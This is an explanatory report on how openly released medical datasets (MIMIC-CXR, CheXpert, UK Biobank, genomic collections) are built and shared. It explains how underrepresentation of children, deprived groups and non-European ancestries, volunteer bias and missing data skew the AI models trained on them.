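# Bias and misuse risks of openly released medical datasets for AI

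## Open medical datasets and how models are built from them

Hospitals, universities and research bodies release collections of patient records, medical images and genetic data so that outside researchers can study them and train artificial intelligence (AI) models on them. A model learns from data on past patients to estimate something about a new one, such as whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia or whether a mole is a melanoma. Its errors depend heavily on that data. If the records leave out some kinds of patients or describe them wrongly, the model may work worse for those patients. Many research groups train on the same few collections, so one flaw can spread to many models. People can also misuse the records or the models. But release also lets outsiders examine the data, and much of the evidence about bias in medical AI comes from people who did so.

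Open medical datasets are older than modern machine learning. Clifford (2026), in *From PhysioNet to foundation models*, identifies the first open health database as the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database of 1980. It contained 48 half-hour heart recordings with a label on every beat, and its makers sent it on magnetic tape to about 100 sites. Two of them, Roger Mark and George Moody, co-founded PhysioNet, a website for physiological and clinical data funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), in 1999. By June 2025 it held 215 databases, plus more than 150 others that require credentials.

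### From a patient's visit to a model's output

Suppose a patient with a cough came to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston, in 2014. A technician took a frontal and a side X-ray, and a radiologist read them and wrote one free-text report. The hospital stored the images and the report for the patient's care, not to build a dataset. These records may now be in MIMIC-CXR, one of the largest public collections of chest X-rays. *MIMIC-CXR Database* (Johnson, Pollard et al., 2024) describes how they would have been added.

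The team first chose a cohort, the group of patients to include. They searched the hospital's electronic records for patients who had a chest X-ray in the emergency department between 2011 and 2016, then collected every chest X-ray those patients had at the hospital in the same years. The dataset therefore excludes people whom the hospital X-rayed only as outpatients, even though a model trained on it might later read outpatients' images. The hospital's ethics board approved the sharing and waived informed consent, so patients were not asked whether to take part.

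The team then removed identifiers, as US health privacy law requires. They gave each patient a random number and shifted the patient's dates to between 2100 and 2200, keeping events in order. X-ray equipment prints text into the image itself, so a program searched each image for text and blacked out anything that looked like a date or a patient identifier, but left marks such as those for orientation. In the reports, software replaced identifying words with three underscores.

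Protecting patients' privacy makes it harder to check a model later. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) shifted dates separately for each patient in *MIMIC-IV*, the companion database of hospital records. Two people admitted in "2130" may therefore have come years apart, and users can place an admission only within a three-year band. Everyone over 89 has the same recorded age, 91. More generally, researchers need metadata (information about each record, such as the patient's age and sex or the scanner) to test whether a model treats groups alike, but, as Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2025) point out in *In the Picture*, the same details make it easier to re-identify people.

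A model also needs a label for each image, which is the answer it should learn to predict, such as "pneumonia present". MIMIC-CXR came with reports but no labels, and a later processed version added labels for 14 findings that software had extracted from the reports. This is the usual method, and *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026), a review of the main collections, describes two others that rely on it. For ChestX-ray14, NIH's chest X-ray dataset, a program picked keywords out of the reports. For CheXpert, from Stanford University, a program marked each of 14 findings as positive, negative or uncertain, and radiologists labelled only a test set of 500 studies by hand. In PadChest, a Spanish collection, radiologists assigned about 27% of the labels by hand. Clifford calls hand labelling impractical for a recent set of more than 10 million heart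 recordings.

The label "pneumonia" in such a dataset usually means that software found pneumonia in a radiologist's report, not that an infection was confirmed. More generally, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues write that a dataset for machine learning "is always a proxy". A model that detects cancer well in a dataset will not necessarily lead to earlier detection or fewer deaths.

A researcher downloads the files and divides them by patient into a training set and a test set. In training, a program feeds the model an image, compares the model's output (a score between 0 and 1) with the label, and adjusts the model's internal settings slightly to shrink the difference. It repeats this over the whole training set, usually many times. The model can learn to use any feature of the image that helps predict the label, whether or not a doctor would recognise it as a medical sign. Testing on held-back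 patients from the same hospital gives a first estimate of the model's errors. External validation, which tests the model on patients from a place or time that supplied none of the training data, is a harder and more informative check.

To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a decision threshold, the score at or above which the output counts as positive. A hospital can then run the model on new patients and, for instance, move flagged X-rays to the top of the radiologist's queue. Matsuo and colleagues cite a trial in which this kind of sorting cut the average wait for a report from 11.2 days to 2.7. Newer models write sentences about an image. One of them, CheXagent, was trained on instructions built from public chest X-ray datasets. Their users may never see a score, but a sentence such as "no pneumonia" is still a yes-or-no answer that can be wrong.

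### Counting a model's errors

Take 100 invented patients, 20 with pneumonia and 80 without, and a model with its threshold at 0.5.

| | Has pneumonia | Does not have pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 16 | 8 |
| Model does not flag the patient | 4 | 72 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the condition whom it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Both change with the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, the model might flag 18 of the 20 patients with the condition and 20 of the 80 without it, which raises sensitivity to 90% and the FPR to 25%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how the harm of a missed pneumonia compares with that of a needless follow-up, which cannot be determined from the data alone.

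Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and most use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. The 20 sick and 80 healthy patients make 1,600 such pairs; if the sick patient has the higher score in 1,440 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5. CheXNet, an early model trained on ChestX-ray14, reached 0.768 for pneumonia according to Matsuo and colleagues, so it ranked a patient with the label above one without it about 77 times in 100. Because the AUROC ignores the threshold, it does not show how many sick patients a hospital will miss at the threshold it chooses.

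All these figures are averages over everyone tested. If the 20 patients with pneumonia are ten women and ten men, and the model flags seven of the women and nine of the men, its sensitivity is 70% for women and 90% for men. The overall figure of 80% hides this gap. But with only ten patients in each group, a difference of two could easily be due to chance. When a dataset has few patients from a group, it is therefore hard even to find out whether a model works poorly for them.

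In this report, bias means systematic error that falls more heavily on some groups of patients than on others, unless another sense is named. Statisticians call an estimate biased when its expected value differs from the true value, regardless of who is affected. For example, a pneumonia rate calculated from emergency patients would overstate the rate in the whole city, and adding more emergency patients would not correct it. In health care, people also use "bias" to mean prejudice, where staff or institutions treat some patients worse because of their race, sex or income.

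These senses overlap, but one can occur without the others. Skin tone affects the accuracy of pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen (Charpignon, Celi and colleagues, *Diversity and inclusion*, 2024), so even a careful and fair-minded nurse will record less accurate readings for some patients. Conversely, if doctors order too few scans for one group, a model that predicts who will get a scan could be equally accurate for every group and still reproduce the neglect.

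### The main datasets and who may download them

People in the field use "open" loosely. MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25* describes over 400 of the site's datasets as "open-source", although a large share require credentials. Access terms determine who can check or misuse the data.

Strictly, an open dataset is one that anyone can download, with at most a registration or a click-through licence. ChestX-ray14 is the clearest example. Google Cloud, which hosts a copy, lists no restrictions on use and asks only for attribution. The archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) is also open, and its page on the Registry of Open Data on AWS gives a command for downloading the files without an account. But licences vary from image to image, and some exclude commercial use. Less than half of the archive is public (549,571 of 1,203,225 images, by ISIC's count).

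Other collections are free but come with conditions on use. Stanford AIMI's *AIMI Shared Datasets* offers CheXpert and other datasets for non-commercial research, with a separate licence for companies. BIMCV's *PADCHEST Dataset Research Use Agreement* prohibits users from passing PadChest on, trying to re-identify anyone in it, or relying on it for patient care.

Credentialed access adds a check on each applicant. To use the MIMIC databases, researchers must complete a course on research with human subjects, verify their identity, and sign an agreement not to share the data or try to identify anyone, to use the data only for lawful scientific research, and to publish their code if they openly publish results. Staff at PhysioNet, which hosts the databases, have about 350 applications a week to check, according to Lyrasis, and PhysioNet's *Latest News* warned in 2026 of significant delays.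 Once approved, researchers can download the files and work on them anywhere.

Under controlled access, someone must also approve the project. PhysioNet offers contributors this option, and applicants then submit a plan for the contributor to accept. The best-known example is UK Biobank, which holds genetic, imaging and lifestyle data on half a million volunteers. From 2012, approved researchers could download its data because, according to UK Biobank, no other way of sharing on that scale was feasible at the time. It later built a cloud platform where researchers analyse the data in place, and its *Applying for a data access exemption* rules out downloading whole genome sequences even for projects with special permission. UK Biobank closed the platform in April 2026, after data appeared for sale on a Chinese website. In *UKB-RAP*, it announced a phased reopening from September, at first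 with no download of results. Genetic data can also be fully open. The 1000 Genomes Project, an international effort that reported its final results in 2015, put the genomes of 2,504 people online for anyone to download.

| Dataset | Contents | Origin | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | Hospital, emergency and intensive-care records of 364,627 patients | One Boston hospital, 2008–2022 | Credentialed |
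| MIMIC-CXR | 377,110 chest X-rays with reports, from more than 65,000 patients | The same hospital, 2011–2016 | Credentialed |
| CheXpert | 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | Free for non-commercial research |
| ChestX-ray14 | 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients | NIH's research hospital | Open |
| PadChest | More than 160,000 chest X-rays of 67,000 patients, with Spanish reports | Valencia region, Spain, 2009–2017 | On application, for research |
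| ISIC Archive | 549,571 public images of skin | Contributing clinics | Open, licence set per image |
| UK Biobank | Genetic, imaging, lifestyle and environmental data on half a million people | Volunteers in the UK | Controlled |
| 1000 Genomes | Genomes of 2,504 people | 26 populations worldwide | Open |

### Why institutions release data, and how few datasets the field relies on

Shared data let other scientists repeat an analysis. Charpignon and colleagues recall a 1996 dataset on right heart catheterisation, a procedure for measuring pressures in the heart. Reanalyses gave conflicting answers, which several teams of biostatisticians needed years to sort out. When different hospitals release data, researchers can also check a result from one hospital at another. Health Imaging reported that this is why the makers of MIMIC-CXR coordinated with those of CheXpert. Data are also shared to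 give poorer institutions access. NIH (2017) hoped that its X-rays would lead to tools for patients in developing countries who have no radiologist to read their scans.

Charpignon and colleagues tested whether sharing data widens participation. They compared papers on AI in intensive care, published from 2010 to 2022, that used MIMIC or eICU, a similar database, with papers that used private data. Authors from low- and middle-income countries made up 10.1% of the first group and 6.2% of the second, while the share of women was about the same in both. The difference is modest, and it concerns who wrote the papers, not whether they found any bias. Because MIMIC and eICU require credentials, the result supports free access after vetting more directly than unrestricted download.

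Researchers rely heavily on a few datasets. PhysioNet counts more than 49,000 articles since 2001 that refer to its resources. According to Matsuo and colleagues, ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert have become the standard benchmarks in chest imaging, and ChestX-ray14 is the usual reference for comparing model designs. MIMIC-IV and MIMIC-CXR both come from one hospital in Boston, and the heart recordings of 1980 came from one of the two hospitals that later merged to form it. Much of what researchers know about medical AI therefore depends on the patients, equipment and record-keeping habits of a few American teaching hospitals.

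## Which patients and populations the data leave out

A dataset is representative of the population a model will be used on if the two match in the characteristics that affect the model's errors. The same X-rays from a Boston emergency department may therefore represent next year's patients there well but patients at a children's clinic in Lagos poorly. In 2021, regulators in the US, the UK and Canada included representative datasets in their ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices, but Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, notes that developers cannot always tell how to show that they comply.

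### How people drop out of a dataset

Sick people can be left out of a training dataset at four points. They may get no care, go to a hospital that shares no data, decline to take part, or be excluded by a rule researchers use to clean the data. Modest differences between groups at each point multiply. In the invented city below, group B makes up 20% of people with pneumonia but only 7% of people in the finished dataset.

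| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have pneumonia | 800 | 200 |
| Get an X-ray (90% of A, 70% of B) | 720 | 140 |
| Get it at a hospital that shares data (50%, 30%) | 360 | 42 |
| Agree to take part (80%, 60%) | 288 | 25 |
| Remain after cleaning (90%, 75%) | 259 | 19 |

Poverty and distance prevent some people from being scanned, but medical judgement also affects who is scanned. Erdman, Heller and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, point out that older adults have more CT and MRI scans because of cancer screening, while doctors try to avoid exposing children to radiation and use ultrasound more often for them. An archive of scans therefore reflects whom doctors chose to scan, which is only loosely related to who was ill.

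The hospital then has to share the data, which takes money and staff time, so large teaching hospitals are better placed to do it than small rural ones. Even data that a hospital says it will share may not be available. Khan, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging*, found 140 collections of eye images that seemed to be public but could download only 94. Another 27 were nominally open but inaccessible, for example because a link was broken or nobody answered a request, and 19 required an agreement, an approval or a payment. Only five of the 94 included images from primary care or screening programmes, compared with 45 that included images from hospitals or eye clinics, so people whose eyes have been examined only by a family doctor or a screening service hardly appear.

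Refusals of consent can skew a dataset if some groups refuse more often than others. This could not happen in MIMIC-CXR because nobody asked its patients for consent. For many other collections, users cannot tell whether refusals shaped the sample. Khan and colleagues found that only 20 of the 94 eye datasets gave any information on consent. Research on children faces stricter consent rules, and institutions often guard children's data more closely. For that reason, Erdman and colleagues had to leave most of the childhood cancer datasets in one large archive out of their count.

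Data cleaning can remove more than half of a dataset's participants. *All of Us* is a US research programme that links volunteers' genomes to their health records. *Genetic underpinnings of the heterogeneous impact of obesity on lipid levels* began with 245,394 participants whose genomes had been sequenced. Demographic data existed for 147,327 of them, and 99,409, about 40% of the original number, remained after people with too short a health record were dropped. The rule is sensible, since two visits to a doctor reveal little about a person's history. But it probably removes a larger share of people who move often, lose their insurance or avoid doctors, because their records are thin.

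When earlier genetic studies include too few people of some ancestries, later studies can also exclude those groups. *Youth Correlates of Genetic Liability to Substance Use Disorders* covers 7,140 American adolescents of European-like or African-like ancestry. The researchers left out 3,959 others from the same cohort who had given DNA and whose data were in the files, partly because no sufficiently large genetic study existed for their ancestries.

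### Volunteer cohorts and UK Biobank

When a dataset relies on volunteers, self-selection can be the main reason some groups are underrepresented. Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank invited 9,238,453 people aged 40 to 69 who lived within about 25 miles of one of its 22 assessment centres, and 503,317 (5.45%) joined. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) found that 8.3% of those invited in the least deprived areas took part, compared with 3.1% in the most deprived. The rate was 9% among people aged 60 or over and 3% among those aged 40 to 44. Women joined somewhat more often than men.

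Participants were also healthier than other people their age, a pattern called the healthy-volunteer effect. Among men aged 45 to 54, 4.6% reported cardiovascular disease and 15% smoked, compared with 10.9% and 22% in a national survey. By ages 70 to 74, the death rate among participants was 46.2% below the national rate for men and 55.5% below it for women. The cohort matched the country much more closely on ethnicity. White people made up 94.6% of participants, compared with 94.5% of that age range in the 2001 census and 91.3% in the 2011 census, so checking only ethnicity against the older census would have revealed almost no bias.

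Fry and colleagues accepted that UK Biobank does not represent the population, but argued that researchers can still use it to study what causes a disease, though not to estimate how common it is. For example, if smoking damages arteries in the same way in everyone, a study of unusually healthy people can still measure the damage, provided that enough of them smoke.

The argument holds only if selection leaves the relationship between cause and disease intact. Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* by comparing the cohort with 687,491 people in the 2011 census who matched the ages and areas that UK Biobank had invited. In the census sample, 9.3% reported poor health, compared with 4.4% in UK Biobank. The link between poor health and being out of work was also only about three-fifths as strong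 in UK Biobank as in the census. People born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger people to report poor health in UK Biobank, but more likely to in the census. Selection can produce such a reversal when both characteristics affect who joins. If older people join mainly when they are well, the older participants will seem healthy for their age.

The usual correction is to weight each participant by one divided by the estimated probability that someone like them would take part. With Fry and colleagues' figures for deprivation, a participant from one of the poorest areas would count for about 32 people (1/0.031) and one from the richest for about 12 (1/0.083). Van Alten and colleagues estimated these probabilities from ten characteristics, including education, health and home ownership. Weighting removed 87% of the bias on average in relationships between yes-or-no characteristics.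 Weights that left out the two characteristics being compared removed about 69%, which is probably a better guide to how well weighting works for characteristics that the census does not record. Weighting also reduced precision, leaving the cohort as informative as a representative sample 32% of its size, or roughly 157,000 people.

The weights made little difference to most of the links between lifestyle and death that van Alten and colleagues examined, which supports Fry and colleagues. But weighting raised the estimated death rate of people who took no exercise from 1.34 to 2.03 times that of people who exercised for more than seven and a half hours a week. It is hard to predict which findings will shift like this. A model that predicts a person's risk must also get the level of risk right, as well as the relationships. If it were trained on data from people who die at around half the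 national rate, it would tend to underestimate risk for the rest of the population until someone recalibrated it.

UK Biobank's scans come from participants who volunteered a second time. Since 2014 it has invited participants back for imaging, aiming to scan about 100,000, and *Quantifying bias in psychological and physical health in the UK Biobank* examines the extra bias this may introduce. Selection also affects the genetic data. According to *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes*, sex appears to be partly heritable through chromosomes that do not determine it, both in UK Biobank and among customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, but not in datasets that enrol people more passively. No known biological mechanism could cause this, but it would arise if some genes influence volunteering differently in men and women. *All of Us* set out to recruit a diverse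 cohort, but it also consists of volunteers, and *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* applies the same kind of correction for volunteer bias.

### Children, and what adult models make of their hearts

UK Biobank excludes children by design, and most other public image collections contain very few. Hua and colleagues reviewed 203 public imaging datasets for a study published in *Nature Health* in April 2026 (summarised in AuntMinnie's *Children ‘almost invisible’ in public imaging datasets*). A third gave no usable ages. The other 135 covered 512,608 patients, of whom 6,026 (1.2%) were children, and only five datasets were devoted to children.

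The size of the shortfall in children's data depends on the comparison. Children make up about 22% of the US population, the figure that Cincinnati Children's *Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?* (2026) leads with. Measured against that share, the datasets contain about one-nineteenth of the expected number of children. But children account for only about 4% of US imaging examinations, which is the fairer comparison for a model that reads scans. Measured against that share, the datasets contain a little under a third of the expected number. The gap also varies by type of scan. For each child's image, there were about 6 adult images in ultrasound, 128 in X-ray, 298 in MRI and 317 in CT.

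Some of these ratios are fragile. Erdman and colleagues' 2025 preprint, an earlier version of the same study with 180 datasets, gave 47 to 1 for X-rays, while the published version gives 128 to 1. A single dataset supplied 70% of the children's X-rays in the preprint, so a decision about one dataset can change the ratio greatly. The evidence that children are scarce overall is much stronger. They still made up only 1.1% of patients when the team removed cancer datasets, which might be expected to skew old. In the 30 most cited datasets, they were 0.8% of patients. The 26 public datasets behind MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, included an estimated 14 children among 8,508 patients.

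To find out how this affects a model, the team chose cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, because its diagnosis depends on age. Doctors diagnose it partly from the width of the heart relative to the chest, and they allow a higher ratio in young children, whose healthy hearts take up more of the chest than adults' do. The team trained four models to detect cardiomegaly, each on a different collection of mostly adult X-rays: ChestX-ray14, CheXpert, PadChest and VinDr-CXR, which comes from two hospitals in Hanoi. For each model, they chose the decision threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity (the share of patients without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) on separate patients from the same collection. They then ran the models on X-rays of healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a hospital in Vietnam, so every flag was a false positive.

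The models wrongly flagged enlarged hearts more often in younger children, with a correlation of −0.93 between age and the false positive rate across ages and models. In *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, Lu, Hua and Erdman report error rates as high as 50% for children under two. Healthy adults showed no consistent trend with age. Children's X-rays also have different contrast, but adjusting for this did not remove the pattern. The models had apparently learned a rule about heart size that holds for adults but not for infants, who were almost absent from the training data.

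All the children came from one hospital, so something about its equipment may have raised the overall error rate. That would not easily explain why the rate fell with age within that hospital, and the model trained on Vietnamese adults showed the same trend as the others. Since every child was healthy, the experiment did not measure how many sick children the models would miss. The models were also research models built for this experiment. The result is still a realistic warning, because doctors often use adult drugs and devices on children when nothing else is available.

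### Where the data come from

MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 each come from a single hospital, in Massachusetts, California and Maryland respectively, so they include patients from the other 47 states only if those patients travelled to one of the three hospitals. Erdman and colleagues counted 15 countries and 41 institutions behind the 30 most cited imaging datasets, but a count like this gives a country that supplies a few dozen patients the same weight as one that supplies 60,000.

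Khan and colleagues' review of eye images covers the years to 2020. Of the 94 datasets they could download, 34 came from Europe, 25 from Asia, 16 from North America, nine from North Africa and the Middle East, two from South America, one from sub-Saharan Africa and none from Oceania. Thirteen had no recorded country. Three datasets held more than half of the 507,724 images, and the median dataset had 50 patients. Diabetic eye disease featured in 35 datasets and cataracts in four, partly because several countries collect eye images when they screen people with diabetes. About three-quarters of the datasets included no demographic information, so the continent was often the only information about who the patients were.

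A count of datasets can also overstate how well a region is represented. *A scoping review of the landscape of health-related open datasets* (Restrepo, Quion and colleagues, 2023) included 141 papers that used open health data from Latin America and identified 61 datasets covering 23 countries. Those datasets include Google Maps, Twitter's data feed and worldwide tallies of Covid-19 cases. Many of the others are government statistics, which are useful for public health but no help in training a model to read a scan. The clinical collections were mostly small. One had 1,229 skin images from 222 patients with leprosy or other skin conditions in Brazil, and another had ultrasound videos of 55 people in Colombia. DATASUS, the data service of Brazil's public health system, supplied data for 54 of the 141 papers, and only 23 papers created their own dataset. Brazil appeared in 83 papers and Suriname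 in 13, mostly because of datasets that cover the whole region.

For images of skin, the clinic's location is a poor substitute for skin tone, the characteristic that matters. An audit has to start from a recorded skin type, usually on the six-level Fitzpatrick scale, which is based on how skin reacts to sunlight. If clinics did not record it, researchers can only guess it from the photograph, and lighting and camera settings distort the guess. Dark skin would be scarce in many collections even if every clinic shared all its images, because melanoma is much rarer in people with dark skin and clinics that photograph suspicious moles therefore see fewer of these patients. A collection could match the population of melanoma patients exactly and still contain too few dark-skinned patients to train or test a model.

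### Ancestry and polygenic scores

In genetics the imbalance is larger, and researchers better understand why it harms prediction. A genome-wide association study (GWAS) compares the DNA of many people, one variant at a time, to find variants that are more common in people with a disease. Researchers usually sort participants into ancestry groups by their genetic similarity to reference samples, such as those from the 1000 Genomes Project. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* acknowledges that a label such as "European ancestry" is shorthand that hides much of the diversity within a group.

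Pomales-Matos, Lyerly and colleagues (2026) report in *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* that people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of all GWAS participants by mid-2025, and that the proportion of mainly European studies has fallen little since the first count in 2009. The GWAS Diversity Monitor, an online tracker, showed 89.31% at its launch in March 2020 and 95.67% at a later date, according to the University of Oxford's *gwas diversity monitor partners link23*. The monitor counts a person again each time a study uses their genome, so a popular cohort can shift the total without anyone new joining. Navoly, in *Ancestral diversity in complex disease genetics*, puts the share of published studies based on European data at 86%.

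According to the GWAS Catalog, a database of published genome-wide association studies (GWAS), around 30% of its studies use UK Biobank, and 70% of these keep only the samples labelled European. Other groups are therefore underrepresented partly because analysts leave out data that participants gave. One reason for leaving them out is that a variant and a disease may both happen to be more common in one group, perhaps because of diet, and a careless analysis of mixed groups will link them. Small numbers also discourage separate analyses. UK Biobank has 8,066 Black participants, too few to detect most of the small effects that a GWAS looks for.

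Researchers turn GWAS results into predictions with a polygenic score, a weighted sum of the variants a person carries:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here x is the number of copies of a variant (0, 1 or 2) and β is its estimated effect from the GWAS. Suppose a score uses three variants with weights of 0.10, 0.05 and −0.02, and a person carries one copy of the first, two of the second and one of the third. The score is 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. Doctors can compare this with other people's scores to judge who is at higher inherited risk.

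A polygenic score built from European data loses accuracy elsewhere partly because variants differ in frequency. A variant with frequency p and effect β contributes 2p(1 − p)β² to the variation in scores between people. For the same effect, a variant at a frequency of 30% contributes about eleven times as much as one at 2%. A score made up of variants that are common in Europe may therefore distinguish poorly between people in populations where those variants are rare. It also omits variants that are common only elsewhere. Navoly gives the example of a variant in the gene *TNNT2* that raises the risk of heart failure. Researchers found it in a study of more than 260,000 Japanese people and could not have detected it in Europeans. African genomes have on average about a million more variants than others, so a European score is likely to omit the most variants in African populations.

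The other cause is that a GWAS seldom identifies the harmful variant itself. Neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so variants close to each other are correlated, which geneticists call linkage disequilibrium. The study usually picks up a marker near the harmful variant and gives that marker a weight. If the correlation between the two is 0.9 in the European data and 0.3 in another population, the marker captures 0.9², or 81%, of the harmful variant's contribution in Europeans but only 0.3², or 9%, in the other population. The score therefore loses most of what it gained from this variant, even though the biology of the disease is the same.

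Correlations between genetic variants differ between populations. As Navoly explains, the people who left Africa 50,000 to 100,000 years ago passed through a bottleneck, a sharp drop in numbers, and their descendants have longer blocks of correlated variants. African populations kept more diversity and have shorter blocks, so a marker chosen in Europeans is less likely to be correlated with its target variant in them.

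Measured accuracy falls roughly as this account predicts. Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite a 2024 test of polygenic scores for cardiovascular disease in which the AUROC was 0.77 for white Europeans, 0.74 for South Asians and 0.66 for people of African ancestry. Another study, in the Los Angeles biobank ATLAS, measured each person's genetic distance from the data used to build the score instead of using group labels. Among African Americans, accuracy fell steadily with distance (a correlation of −0.88). Across the biobank, scores for the most distant tenth of people were about a quarter as accurate as those for the nearest tenth. Distance does not explain all of the variation, since accuracy also differs between biobanks for people with the same ancestry label, presumably because the biobanks recruited differently and their participants live differently. In one study of heart disease, a multi-ancestry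 score was more strongly associated with disease in South Asians than in Europeans.

The same gap affects genetic tests for single harmful variants, because laboratories interpret a variant by looking for it in existing data. In another study that Pomales-Matos and colleagues cite, 39.8% of people from under-represented minorities tested for inherited heart muscle disease received an inconclusive result, compared with 24.6% of white patients.

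### Measuring how well a dataset matches a population

Lists of percentages are awkward to track as a dataset grows. The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), a US collection that began with images of Covid-19 patients, uses a single number instead, which *Longitudinal assessment of demographic representativeness* describes. It is the Jensen–Shannon distance between two sets of shares: P, the share of each group in the dataset, and Q, its share in the reference population. Let M be the average of the two, M = (P + Q)/2. Then

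D(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x))

distance = √(½D(P‖M) + ½D(Q‖M))

where the sum runs over the groups x. The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two have no group in common.

Children, for example, make up 1.2% of patients in the public image datasets and 22% of the US population, so M, the average of the two distributions, is 11.6% children and 88.4% adults.

- D(P‖M) = 0.012 × log₂(0.012/0.116) + 0.988 × log₂(0.988/0.884) ≈ 0.119
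- D(Q‖M) = 0.22 × log₂(0.22/0.116) + 0.78 × log₂(0.78/0.884) ≈ 0.062
- distance = √((0.119 + 0.062)/2) ≈ 0.30

The distance is only 0.08 when the reference is children's 4% share of imaging examinations. Both distances are correct, but a reader learns very little from either without knowing its reference population.

MIDRC's researchers measured the demographic distance between all its patients and the 2020 US census, and between its Covid-19 patients and the national count of cases. By April 2023 the collection had more than 55,000 patients from nine sites. The match changed as hospitals joined, which is a good reason to keep measuring it. More than 30% of the national case records lacked race and more than 40% lacked ethnicity, so some of the distance reflected blank fields rather than missing patients. Black patients were substantially over-represented compared with the general population,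 but the distance alone cannot show this, because it rises whether a group has too many patients or too few and does not identify the group. The researchers suggest supplementing it with a ratio used in clinical trials, which divides a group's share of the participants by its share of the people with the disease.

A model can work less well for some groups even when the dataset has the same mix of groups as the patient population. Suppose that 95% of the people with some disease belong to group A and 5% to group B, and that a test set has the same shares. If the model's sensitivity is 0.90 in group A and 0.60 in group B, its overall sensitivity is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.885, which looks good. It would be 0.75 if the groups were equal in size. Even if the model missed every patient in group B, its overall sensitivity would still be 0.855.

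The test set also gives only a rough estimate of the model's sensitivity in group B. The model finds 30 of the group's 50 patients with the disease, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.74, so the model might miss a quarter of these patients or more than half. Narrowing the interval to 5 percentage points either side would take about 370 such patients, and a test set that matched the population's shares would then need about 7,400 people with the disease. It is cheaper to recruit extra patients from group B and report each group separately, although the test set then no longer resembles the population.

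In training data, too, a share that is fair by population may supply too few examples to learn from, and the disease may be harder to detect in one group however many examples there are. Only experiments that rebalance the training data can show how much extra examples help. Erdman and colleagues argue that the safety of the resulting models for children is what matters, even though by their own yardstick raising children to 4% of patients might seem a reasonable target. A model trained on thousands of adults and only a handful of infants would still classify an infant's heart as large.

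## Missing values, wrong labels and misleading cues in the records

Even when a dataset includes a patient, the patient's record can be incomplete, wrong or misleading. A blood test result may be missing, an instrument may have read too high, or software may have extracted the wrong label from a radiologist's report. An image may also show something, such as a chest drain, that reveals the diagnosis but isn't a sign of the disease. These flaws can make models less accurate, and they cause bias when they affect some groups of patients more than others.

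### Why a test is missing

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. Blood tests for lactate, which builds up when organs are short of oxygen, illustrate the three categories. If a laboratory drops one tube in fifty, results are missing completely at random, and the remaining results are a fair sample. If doctors test older patients more often but otherwise ignore how ill a patient seems, results are missing at random. Despite the name, this means that the chance of a missing result depends on information in the record, in this case age, but on nothing else, so researchers can estimate the result from patients of the same age. If doctors test people who look grey and confused, and nobody records how they looked, results are missing not at random. The untested patients then probably have lower lactate than tested patients of the same age, but researchers cannot tell from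 the data how much lower.

Formally, let R stand for whether a value Y is missing and X for everything the record does contain. Values are missing at random when

P(R | X, Y) = P(R | X)

and missing not at random when the chance of a gap still depends on Y once X is known.

Clinicians choose which tests to order, so the absence of a result carries information. Hospitals take most blood samples early in the morning so that results are ready for ward rounds, and a sample taken at another hour often means that someone was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the time a doctor orders a test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. *Discovery of data quality issues in electronic health records*, a review of intensive-care data, reports that more than 80% of values are missing for some variables in MIMIC-III, the predecessor of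 MIMIC-IV. It also cites work in which over 40% of the predictors that software selected as most useful were indicators that a measurement was missing.

Sicker patients have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia at a New York medical centre in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014). Patients with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A rule that keeps only patients with plenty of data, like the one that shrank the *All of Us* sample, may therefore select for illness as well as access to care.

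Developers can give a model an input that marks which values are missing. This often improves predictions, but it makes the model depend on how one hospital keeps its records. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), which concerns bloodstream infections from catheters, gives the example of nurses who must start ticking a box for every routine check because managers now assess them on it. A blank box used to suggest that a patient was doing well, but after the change it might mean nothing, and the model's predictions would shift even though patients' health had not changed.

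More often, developers fill the gaps (a step called imputation) or ignore them. *Potential source of bias in AI models* cites a 2017 evaluation of 107 risk tools built on health records, 49 of which did not account for missing data. Developers commonly fill a gap with a normal value, assuming that doctors skip tests they expect to be normal. This assumption is reasonable if doctors judge every group equally well, but wrong for a group whose illness they tend to overlook.

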